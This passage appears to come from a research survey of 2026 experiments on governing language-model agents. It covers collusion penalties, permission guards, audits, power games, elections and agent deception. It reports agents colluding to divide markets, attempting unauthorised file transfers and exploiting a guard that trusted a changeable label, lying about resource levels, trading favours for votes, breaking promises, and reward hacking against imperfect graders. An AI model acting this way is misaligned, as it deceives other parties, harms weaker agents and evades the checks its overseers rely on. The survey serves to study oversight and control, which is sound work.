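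A firm could break this arrangement by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, which would earn it an extra $200 once. If the rival then went back to competing, the firm would lose $356 in every later round. By the condition for repeated games, dividing the market is stable for any δ of at least 0.36.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rule about collusion. In the second, their prompts banned coordinating output, leaving a product to the competitor and restricting production to raise prices. The prompts also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program watched the firms and penalized them.

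### The governance graph

The program followed a governance graph, a public file that lists each status a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active. Evidence of collusion can move it to a warning, then to fines and finally to suspension. The first level of fine takes 35 percent of the firm's profit for the round, the second 75 percent and the third all of it, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must stop production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

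The graph also has paths out of sanctions. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm that behaves well for two rounds in a row earns a credit it can use to lower its fine by one level. These are software versions of the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons.

Two components run the graph. The Oracle looks for signs of collusion in the public market data, using fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks whether the firms change output in step, whether their quantities stay unusually similar, whether one firm dominates a product and whether a firm concentrates on one product. The Controller then applies the penalties. It can make only the moves the file lists, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

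The researchers wrote the rules in a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom proposed in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). A full rule in this grammar has five parts. The table shows one of the market's rules beside an example traffic rule from *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, 2010).

| Part | What it specifies | Traffic rule | Market rule |
|---|---|---|---|
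| Attribute | Who has to follow the rule | You | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic | Whether they must, may or must not act | must | must |
| Aim | The action | stop your car | choose its quantities independently |
| Condition | When and where this applies | at a red light | when the Oracle detects evidence of collusion |
| Or else | The penalty for a breach | or the police officer will give you a ticket | or the firm moves from active to warning |

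A statement without an "or else" is a norm in this grammar. The written ban was a norm because it mentioned regulatory scrutiny but attached no definite penalty. In Crawford and Ostrom's original version, an "or else" also needs another rule that provides for its enforcement. The Controller's instructions serve as that rule in the market.

The market rule wrongly treats detection by the Oracle as a condition, the part of the grammar that should specify when a duty applies. Firms have a duty to choose independently in every round, whether or not the Oracle has detected anything, so detection belongs in the "or else". The distinction matters because a firm can collude without being detected, or set off the Oracle while competing honestly.

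### What the ban and the penalties achieved

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half the configurations paired two copies of one model and half paired different models. The researchers graded collusion by how much each firm specialized and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with what competing firms would do.

| Degree of collusion | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
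|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

With the costs in the example, a competing firm would put about 64 percent of its output into its cheaper product. A firm that put more than about 84 percent there would count as severely collusive.

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 5 under the governance graph, and the average degree of collusion fell in all six configurations. The written ban made no reliable difference overall, but its effect depended on the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average degree of collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

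The threat of penalties alone did not make firms follow the rules. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first penalty or warning took effect around the fifth round. It issued 303 warnings, 12 suspensions and 427 fines, or nearly five fines a run.

The fines were large enough to cancel the gain from collusion if firms paid them often enough. In the example, a firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market, and a 35 percent fine on its $1,800 profit costs it $630. That fine removes the gain if the firm pays it in at least 57 percent of the rounds in which it colludes. A fine of the whole profit removes the gain if the firm pays it in at least 20 percent of those rounds. Like the version of the deterrence condition in *Institutional AI*, this calculation leaves out false alarms, so it overstates how well the fines separate colluding firms from honest ones.

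### Other explanations for the market result

Under the governance graph, agents faced penalties and also received a notice each round with their current standing, the other firm's standing and advice on how to recover. The advice was to diversify across products and avoid lasting specialization, and following it lowers the measured degree of collusion. Agents with the written ban got the same text every round and no feedback. Researchers could separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines by sending the notices without collecting any fines.

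The measures used to judge success also triggered some of the penalties. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Total supply is the same as when they divide the market, so customers still pay $70, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. But neither firm specializes or dominates a product, so the researchers' scale would show no collusion. The Oracle might still notice that the firms' quantities were too similar, but no one could tell from the published grades whether firms had switched to this subtler arrangement. Total profit fell by 16 percent under the graph, which suggests more competition, though fines account for part of the fall.

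The experiment also compared a tuned institution with a single wording of a ban. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried several versions of the graph and dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division. They then fixed one version and collected fresh runs. This guards against picking a lucky result but doesn't show how an untested graph would perform.

Penalties helped less in a pricing experiment with a different model. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. The agents charged $1.67 on average with no ban, and $1.64 when another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and fined them. The fines were only a few percent of profit, while collusion had raised profit by about 23 percent, so an agent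 could pay them and still gain from colluding.

Telling these agents to avoid collusion made them worse at setting prices. The average price rose to $1.90, which hurt customers, and the agents' own profits fell. The same kind of prompt worked better on GPT-5.4. A written ban may therefore fail because a model cannot work out what the ban requires, even if it is not trying to evade it.

Besides penalties, differences between agents can reduce collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that agents with the same patience and the same data raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level, compared with 10 percent when they differed in patience and 7 percent when they had unequal access to data. Differences in model size did not reduce collusion, which fits the result in *Institutional AI* that mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as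 identical ones. Open records can help a cartel enforce its agreement, just as they help users of a commons enforce restraint.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a version of the governance graph in a barter market where agents could accept goods and then fail to deliver their own. All 18 agents used DeepSeek-V3. From round 51, they added more and more agents programmed to cheat. The table shows the average benefit to an honest agent under four of the eight arrangements they tested.

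| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Governance graph | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 189 | 160 | 685 |
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |

The graph made a difference only when there were cheats, as expected of a system that penalizes cheating. The mediator did better because neither side could cheat once both had handed it the trade. But Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the small gap between the graph and communication alone could be due to chance.

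### Permission to share a file

A written rule did much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from the POLIS research programme. The study consisted of 5,280 short episodes across several experiments.

In the main experiment, an agent works for an organization called Alpha and has a confidential file that needs specialist work. It can give the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organization, Beta. The agent is allowed to send the file to Beta only if it gets approval or uses an authorized procedure to remove the sensitive content. Sending the file to Beta earns 10 points, or 9 if the agent gets approval first. Keeping the work inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the episode.

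Four models each faced 96 scenarios under six sets of rules, giving 384 episodes per set. The guards in the last two rows were programs that could block an action, after which the agent could try something else.

| Rules | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
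| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that trusts the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that tracks the original permission | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

Without any rules, the violation rate rose from zero to 21 percent when the reward for the inside route fell from 10 points to 2. The short rule described the boundary between the organizations. The detailed rule also prohibited crossing it even when an outside specialist was better, stated that ordinary processing did not lift a restriction, and directed agents to use the inside route or ask for approval. Giving agents the original permission as well did not improve on the detailed rule, and seven violations occurred.

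The first guard worked as designed but failed because it relied on a label that could change during ordinary work without anyone with authority lifting the restriction. All 22 violations came from the 96 episodes that Abdullah X had built to test this weakness. The second guard checked the original permission and any authorized changes to it, and had no violations in the same episodes.

Models differed greatly in how often they exploited the weakness. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. In a smaller set of difficult cases with three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first guard allowed violations in 13.9 percent of episodes. The detailed rule and the second guard again allowed none.

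Both the detailed rule and the second guard resulted in no completed violations, but agents with the detailed rule never attempted one. In 51 episodes, agents under the second guard attempted a violation and the guard blocked it each time. The agents still finished the task properly in 44 of those episodes. Nothing would stop a future model that ignored the written rule, but the guard would still work as long as every transfer passed through it and the record of permissions was sound.

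Neither zero proves that violations cannot happen. A result of 0 in 384 is compatible with a true rate of almost 1 percent. The second guard's score was also partly guaranteed by the test's design, because the test judged violations by the same permissions that the guard checked. In practice, those permission records might be incomplete or wrong.

The detailed rule did better than the first guard, but the two conditions differed in the information agents had as well as in how the rules were enforced. Agents with the rule learned that processing a file leaves its restriction in place, while agents under the first guard learned only which record the guard would check. The experiment therefore does not show that written rules are better than guards. The story had three roles, but only one agent made any decisions, and the task ended as soon as that agent handed the file to a qualified specialist.

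### Why a written rule failed in the market but protected the file

In the file experiment, an agent that obeyed the rule by asking for approval lost only 1 of 10 points. In the market example, a firm that competed instead of dividing the market gave up $356 of its $1,800, or about a fifth. The written ban also included an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximize the firm's own profit. Over many rounds, those could be the quantities that divided the market, so this instruction could conflict with the ban.

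The file rule was also easier to apply than the ban on dividing the market. Sending a file to Beta without permission is a single act that an agent can recognize beforehand, whereas dividing a market is a pattern that two firms create together over many rounds. Even an honest firm makes more of the product it can make cheaply, and the ban gave no figure for how much specialization was too much. That makes "do not leave a product to your competitor" closer to "do not make excessive use of the pool" than to "take at most ten units an hour".

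The chance to learn from experience may also have mattered. The market agents were told to explore different strategies and settle on the most profitable one, and they had many rounds of results to learn from. An agent with a file could take at most six actions and could not learn from earlier episodes that breaking the rule worked to its advantage.

These explanations are plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, and no study has varied the features one at a time. Researchers could give the firms a precise limit, such as putting no more than 70 percent of output into one product, and attach no penalty. If collusion fell, the vagueness of the original ban would be part of the explanation. They could also remove the option of approval from the file experiment, so that obeying the rule meant losing up to eight points. If the detailed rule then failed, the easy alternative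 would explain much of its earlier success.

The wording of a rule can have a large effect even when payoffs stay the same. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents had to contribute enough to reach a shared target, and a rule determined which of them would be eliminated if they fell short. In a one-round test with GPT-5.1, the targeted agent was eliminated in 22 percent of games when the rule did not identify it and in 81 percent when it did. Over repeated rounds, agents worked out the hidden rule from which agents had been eliminated, so withholding the targeted agent's identity only delayed the effect.

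Chen also compared five elimination rules across seven models. The safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro differed from the safest rule for the other six. A designer who tests a rule on one model should therefore retest it before changing models.

### Showing agents a cap

Another POLIS experiment resembles the computing pool. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity, and each can see how much all four tasks need and what they are worth. Each agent makes one request. If the requests add up to more than 100, the program scales them all down in proportion.

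In two conditions, the program cut any request above 30 units down to 30. The conditions differed only in whether agents could see this cap. Some agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 once they knew the cap.

| Agents' goal | Asked for exactly 30, cap hidden | Asked for exactly 30, cap visible |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 |
| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 |

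Some agents seem to have treated the limit as a suggested amount. The effect was small, and it disappeared when Abdullah X added a sentence that described 30 as a ceiling and told agents to request only what they needed. In the computing pool, the rule "take at most ten units an hour" could similarly lead a few agents to take ten units when they need only six. The designer can keep the rule public so that agents can follow it, and add an instruction to request only what they need.

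Telling agents to serve the group can also reduce the value they capture. When agents running GPT-4.1 Mini pursued their own payoff without a cap, they captured 99.7 percent of the available value. When they pursued total welfare, this fell to 82.5 percent, because some agents asked for enough to cover others' needs as well as their own. A hidden cap raised it to 95.8 percent and a visible cap to 90.3 percent. Abdullah X noticed this pattern after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later experiment.

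In *Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2026) trained a governing agent to decide, at each step of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, how much of the context and history the language-model agents could see. The agents cooperated more than they did under fixed rules for sharing information, although the game's payoffs never changed.

### Audits and false reports

The programs in these experiments could read the actions they judged. Many real monitors must rely on agents' reports, which may be false. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated a group that makes decisions from its members' reports. Some members have an incentive to report an option that benefits them instead of what they observed. An auditor inspects a share of the reports. Han separately varied that share, whether an inspection could expose a false report, and the size of the sanction.

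Without audits, the group made the right decision 26.5 percent of the time. Auditing 10 percent of reports raised this to 53.5 percent and cut the share of decisions that served a member's private interest from 67.6 to 39.8 percent. Auditing also raised accuracy more than improving members' information by one step without audits.

When an inspection could not expose a false report, none of the four levels of sanction improved accuracy. The deterrence condition predicts this, because such an inspection carries no information. If there are no false alarms, an auditor that inspects a tenth of the reports and always recognizes a false one needs a sanction of at least ten times the gain from lying. If inspections expose only half of the false reports, the sanction must be at least twenty times the gain. Han's result for uncheckable reports follows from how the simulation works, so it illustrates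 the theory but doesn't test it on real agents. Designers can still take it as a warning against raising penalties before finding out whether inspectors can recognize a violation.

Han also used the simulated reports to test a language model that made the group's final decision. When the auditor inspected a quarter of the reports, the model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 80 percent. Reorganizing the reports that had passed inspection into a clearer summary produced no detectable further gain. The language model benefited from better evidence, but the agents that responded to the audit were simulated.

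When Llama and Mistral models replaced them, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, whatever the chance of an audit or the size of the sanction. Han had decided in advance to run the larger experiment only if the models adapted their behaviour, so it did not take place. The result is reassuring about these models in this task, but it does not show whether audits reduce misreporting, because there was none to reduce. Before crediting an audit with honest reports, a designer should check whether the same agents misreport without it.

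The models may have been honest because of their training, or they may not have worked out that lying would increase their payoff. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. Models in that experiment chose how fully to report the factors behind an answer. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, they overwhelmingly picked the report with the highest payoff. This led them to leave factors out under one audit rule and report truthfully under another. When the prompt only described the audit rule that favoured the truth, they chose the truthful report much less often. An agent may therefore fail to respond to a well-designed audit because it hasn't calculated how the audit affects its payoff. The designer could state the payoffs, but this would also make any flaw in the audit easier to exploit.

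Models can also learn about penalties through experience instead of calculation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) studied models during training, when they were rewarded by an imperfect automatic grader and could learn to exploit its mistakes. Occasional audits checked their answers and imposed fines. The study compared a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50, a 5 percent chance of 20 and a 20 percent chance of 5, which all have the same expected fine. Frequent audits with small fines worked better. For every tenfold increase in the chance of an audit, the share of comparisons in which a separate judge preferred the model's answers rose by 3.9 percentage points. People in Baumann and Friehe's experiment likewise responded more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size. The training result may not apply to a deployed agent that reads about an audit in its instructions and has never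 been fined.

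## Experiments on unequal power among language-model agents

A rule that treats every agent alike may fail when one agent can take more than the others, control what they know, or push losses onto them. Borah adapted the boss and king games for language models to test what happens when one agent can take more or misinform the others.

### Bosses and kings with a pool that refills

The simulation, SovSim, gives four copies of one model the $120 pool from the human game, with the same payoffs. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the group can take $60 a round, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. The game lasts up to 12 rounds, but if less than $12 remains after a round, the pool collapses and the game ends.

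Three versions match the human ones: equals who can each take up to $30 a round, a boss who moves after three workers under the same limit, and a king who moves after three peasants and has no limit. In a fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round. The announcement may be false, and the peasants see only that figure before they choose.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

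| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
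| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 55 runs) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

The survival rate was on average 34.5 percent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king who made announcements. A boss made no difference to survival in six of the eleven models. Only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash sustained every pool under a king who made no announcements.

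The boss and the king differ only in the limit on how much they can take, so comparing them shows the effect of that limit. In the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. Comparing a boss with equals is less informative, because the boss moves last and knows what the others took.

Borah likens the boss's limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but neither game has penalties. The limit works like the scheduler that refuses requests above ten units. It is also loose, since a boss can take twice the sustainable share. A limit of $15 on all four agents would have made collapse impossible.

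A pool can survive while its users receive very unequal shares. GPT-5's bosses usually took about $30 a round, and the workers kept the pool going by taking about $9 each. At those amounts, a boss earns about $26 a round and a worker about $19.

SovSim's efficiency score can also mislead because it rewards groups for taking money from the pool, so total payoff is the better measure of how well a group did. A group gets the top score if it takes $720 over the game, an average of $60 a round. However, a group earns $3 for every $3 it leaves in the pool and only $1 for every $3 it takes. A group that took nothing would earn the maximum of $1,440 and score zero. Among equal agents, Llama's groups had a perfect score and earned $920, while GPT-4o's scored 0.81 and earned $1,052.

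The five runs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely response each time, and some models produced identical results in all five. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's survival rate under a king fell from 100 to 80 percent.

### Why kings emptied the pool

Even a selfish king had good reason to wait before emptying the pool. In one of GPT-4o's games, the peasants took $12 each and left $84. The king took $15, which earned it $22.25 for the round and let the pool refill. Taking all $84 would have earned it $28 and ended the game. A king that waited until the last round to take everything would earn about $273 over the game, almost ten times as much.

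Borah gave six models separate tests of the skills the game requires, with 50 questions each. All six answered at least 92 percent of the questions about payoffs over several rounds correctly, and GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in another test. But in the game, GPT-4o-mini kings took an average of $73 in the first round, and every pool collapsed immediately. Designers therefore cannot infer how an agent will use power from its answers to questions about the game.

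Borah also reports that pools failed sooner when kings took a larger share of what remained. That correlation is partly arithmetic, because a king who takes more leaves less to refill the pool. The labels "king" and "peasant" seem to matter little, since replacing them with neutral names barely changed the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o's restraint depended on having future rounds. Its kings usually took about $15 to $20 until the last round and then about $75, explaining that the pool no longer needed to refill. The peasants gave the same reason for taking more. Patient, selfish agents would behave the same way, so GPT-4o's good record is weak evidence that it would treat weaker agents well when it no longer needed the resource.

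### False announcements

When kings could announce the pool's size, they gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds across six models. Five models usually understated the pool, which could persuade the peasants to leave more for the king, while GPT-4o-mini overstated it. The prompt encouraged false announcements by telling the king that the figure "does not need to match" the truth and asking for its announcement strategy. The experiment therefore shows how kings use permission to mislead, but provides little evidence of how often they would lie without it.

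In these six models, false announcements caused no statistically detectable further drop in how long the pool lasted. But they made payoffs less equal, and the king's average share of what the peasants left rose from 56 to about 65 percent. Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was not part of that analysis, changed much more. Its king took more than an equal sustainable share in one of 12 rounds without announcements, but in every round with them, and the pool then collapsed after three rounds.

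Detecting lies did not help the peasants much. In a separate test, o4-mini recognized every false announcement, but its pools still collapsed in all five runs. SovSim's peasants cannot talk to one another, punish the king or leave. They can respond only by changing how much they take, and taking more makes the pool collapse sooner.

### Comparison with human kings

Human kings took about $48 on average, including their first $30. Kings played by GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini took much less, between about $13 and $29, while Llama's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $73. Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings came closest to the human average, but this compares the $17.40 they took in the first round with $18.16, which is only what human kings took beyond their first $30.

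Even the corrected comparison is uneven, because the human kings played only once and had no later rounds to consider. GPT-4o's kings were closer to that situation in their last round, when they took about $75.

As with human players, removing the limit did more harm than letting one player move last. The model kings had more to lose than the human ones because their pool refilled, which should have made them more careful. Kings from GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going to the end, and those from DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3 did so in some runs, but kings from the other seven models never did.

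### Who bears the loss when a group fails

A strong agent can also benefit by letting a shared loss fall on a weaker one. Chen tested this in 33,924 games with seven models. In each game, three agents held a total of 12 units, divided in one of 19 ways, and had up to three rounds to contribute a target of 1 to 12 units. Under most of the rules, a failed round eliminated one agent, along with any units it still held. If the group was still short after the last round, all the survivors were eliminated. Agents were instructed to survive and become the richest.

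Chen kept the agents, goals and starting positions the same and changed only the rule about who would bear the loss. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone | One at random | One chosen by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
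| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Within each model, the gap between the safest and most dangerous rules ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points.

Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units, the target is 10, and the rule eliminates the poorest agent if a round falls short. The agent with 6 units has a reason to hold back, because if it gave all 6 and the round still fell short, it would become the poorest. If everyone holds back, the rule eliminates the agent with 1 unit, and the other two can still contribute the 10 units later. One agent in a similar position wrote that giving nothing would "ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated". Under this rule, the poorest agent was eliminated in 30 to 87 percent of games, depending on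 the model. The rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 combinations of holdings and target.

Targeting the richest can be worse for the group. If everyone holds back in the same example, the rule removes the agent with 6 units, and the other two have only 6 units between them, too few to reach the target of 10. But if the richest agent can meet the whole target alone, it can save itself by doing so, which also protects the others. Gemini 3 Pro's agents often did this, and only 9 percent of them were lost.

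A vote gives weaker agents a say but does not necessarily protect them. In failed games with GPT-5.1, first-round contributions fell to 5 percent of the target because agents kept their units as bargaining power. Some planned to argue that the richest should bear the loss, although they could not communicate in the game. Agents voted out both rich and poor agents, and each removal made the target harder to reach.

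The rules differ in both the incentives they give agents and the wording agents read. The one-round test with GPT-5.1 isolates the effect of wording because the payoffs stayed the same. Naming the poorest agent as the one that would bear the loss raised its elimination rate from 22 to 81 percent. Average contributions were 29 percent of the target with the name and 129 percent without it.

In three-round games, leaving out the name lowered the rate only from 87 to 65 percent. After the first elimination, agents inferred whom the rule targeted in about two-thirds of their written explanations. Under the rule that removed the richest agent, secrecy increased losses by 29 percentage points because that agent could no longer tell that it had to save itself. Hiding who bears a loss is therefore a poor substitute for changing the rule.

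The instruction to become the richest probably encouraged some of this behaviour, but it does not explain most of it. In the three-round games, a cooperative goal reduced elimination of the poorest only from 87 to 68 percent.

### Electing a leader

Elections might let weaker agents choose a leader who will not exploit them. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, using a version of GovSim's fishery. In the main experiments, eight agents fished for up to six cycles. Only the leader saw the true catches and remaining stock, which it then reported to the others. It could not enforce its policy.

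The researchers gave leaders personalities that ranged from competitive to altruistic. A "prosocial" leader valued both its own catch and the group's. In groups with elections, four candidates published policies each cycle and the other agents voted. The table gives results for GPT-4o when the instructions encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Average cycles survived (out of 6) | Runs that lasted all six cycles | Total catch |
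|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 5.2 | 80% | 182 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 3.2 | 40% | 165 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

Across all models and settings, groups with elections survived 129 percent longer than groups without leaders and 35 percent longer than groups with fixed leaders. But the average for fixed leaders includes competitive leaders, who took about 35 units a cycle for themselves in the GPT-4o runs, when a sustainable share was about six. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elections. Elections are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which agent can be trusted to lead.

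Voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes. Elections worked less well when agents were allowed to deceive and more of the candidates were selfish. In that setting, only 10 percent of GPT-4o's runs lasted all six cycles.

The comparison with leaderless groups probably overstates the benefit of voting. Leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, while half the members of groups with elections had assigned personalities, including altruists who took small catches. Some of the improvement may have come from the altruists' restraint. Running the same mixed groups without elections would separate the two effects.

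### Elections that rarely remove anyone

A leader with the power to punish may be harder to replace. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a shared fund. A manager saw what each agent contributed, while the workers saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gave a worker three. In games with elections, the agents voted on the manager every five rounds.

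Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, with the job passing between Grok and Claude. Challengers split the opposing votes, so the incumbent could win without a majority. First voting on whether to keep the manager, and only then on a successor, would avoid that problem.

Voters may have kept the same managers because they were satisfied, so low turnover does not prove that the elections failed. Mixed groups with an elected manager contributed something in 99 to 100 percent of cases. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits, but cooperation was weaker when the manager's job rotated every round than when one agent kept it throughout. They did not test longer fixed terms.

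Paying the manager encouraged private deals. When the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered favours for votes, but a salary of 5 tokens a round led Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok to offer them too. GPT-4o made no such offers in either case. Agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from promise to result.

Making punishments public, with the manager's reasons, may have helped keep agents honest. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises about contributions when everyone could see the punishments, and 2 to 4 percent when punishments were anonymous. Qwen broke about 21 percent in both conditions. There were five runs per condition and no estimates of random variation, so the small differences may be due to chance.

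The study probably credits managers with too much of the improvement in cooperation. Grok contributed something in 16 percent of cases with no manager and no communication, and in 100 percent with both. But in another experiment, communication alone raised its rate to about 95 percent. Qwen contributed in 62 percent of cases with communication alone, and in 56 to 76 percent with a manager as well. The study also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave one token counted the same as one that gave 20.

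### Better information for weaker agents

A weak agent might protect itself better if it knew what a stronger agent knew. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied expert agents who knew more than their customers about which treatment the customers needed. Self-interested experts consistently intended to defraud customers, and repeated markets achieved only about 31 percent of the possible gains. Telling experts to care about total welfare raised this to 88 percent, but the experts then lost heavily. Experts who disliked inequality avoided such losses when customers could verify the treatment. Verification can therefore help the stronger party deal fairly without heavy losses, while also protecting the weaker party.

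Checking every statement may be unnecessary. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports that occasional random audits deterred better-informed agents from deceiving even when the temptation was strong.

Agents with accurate information about a shared resource sometimes leave less of it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents that could see only their neighbours with agents that could also see the true state of the whole resource. When the resource was plentiful, informed agents left 57 percent of it, while uninformed agents left 73 percent. Both groups lied about equally often, in 65 to 70 percent of cases, but informed agents made more empty threats and fewer misleading statements. An accurate meter would stop a king from misstating the pool's size, but the peasants might respond by taking more.

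Public promises can also hurt an agent that believes them. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents split a restaurant bill and announced beforehand whether they would order a cheap or an expensive meal. A Llama agent in a group of Claude agents trusted their announcements of cheap meals and ordered one too, but the Claude agents ordered expensive ones. The Llama agent earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, so the harm depends on how much agents gain by breaking their promises.

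### Taxes, rules and the power to overrule

Changing what a strong agent gains from overuse may work better than asking it to be altruistic. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulated nine farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia over 100 years. Upstream households had first access to the water. When the researchers told the language-model farmers to be altruistic, downstream households still fell into debt with all three models tested.

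A tax that rose with water use had a much larger effect. Without it, the poorest household ended with a debt of 246 and the richest with savings of 3,310. With a moderate tax, they ended with savings of 4,042 and 4,620. But in both cases, a mathematical program chose the farmers' actions by calculating an equilibrium. Shi and colleagues therefore show that the tax removes the incentive to overuse water, but not that language-model farmers would respond to it.

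Weaker agents may not get such a measure by writing it themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, one group adopted a minimum contribution and wrote that shortfalls would be "automatically adjusted", but nothing in the simulation made the adjustment. Even in Rehm's fishery, where a program enforced the laws, the ability to make laws stopped improving the group's chances of survival once the fishery could no longer support all five agents.

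Appeal to a reviewer is another possible protection, but a reviewer can also overturn good decisions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested rules about when a reviewer could replace another agent's answer. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of permitted actions stopped it from replacing correct answers with wrong ones in only one of the two models tested, and that model also declined some useful corrections. This suggests that designers should measure how often a reviewer spoils correct answers and how often it fails to fix wrong ones before giving it the final say, although the experiment did not test appeals by a weaker agent against a stronger one.

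None of these experiments tests a boycott. SovSim could test one if the pool refilled only when the peasants paid for its upkeep, as in the canal game. The peasants could then respond to a greedy king by withholding money instead of taking more. Researchers could compare peasants who decide separately with peasants who can agree to stop paying together, and see whether either group persuades the king to leave more in the pool.

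## Observations of automated agents in open systems

Programs with different owners already share systems that nobody set up as an experiment. Some programs keep a public ledger, others copy pages from the web, and since January 2026 language-model agents have had their own social network. The owners have money or attention at stake, and some look for ways around the rules.

### Automatic penalties on Ethereum

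Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs called validators propose blocks of new transactions and vote on which blocks to accept. To run one, an owner deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency. This deposit, or stake, earns rewards, but the network takes part of it if the validator breaks certain rules. In April 2026 owners had 38.8 million ETH staked, 32 percent of the supply, according to *When Staking Rewards Compound* (2026).

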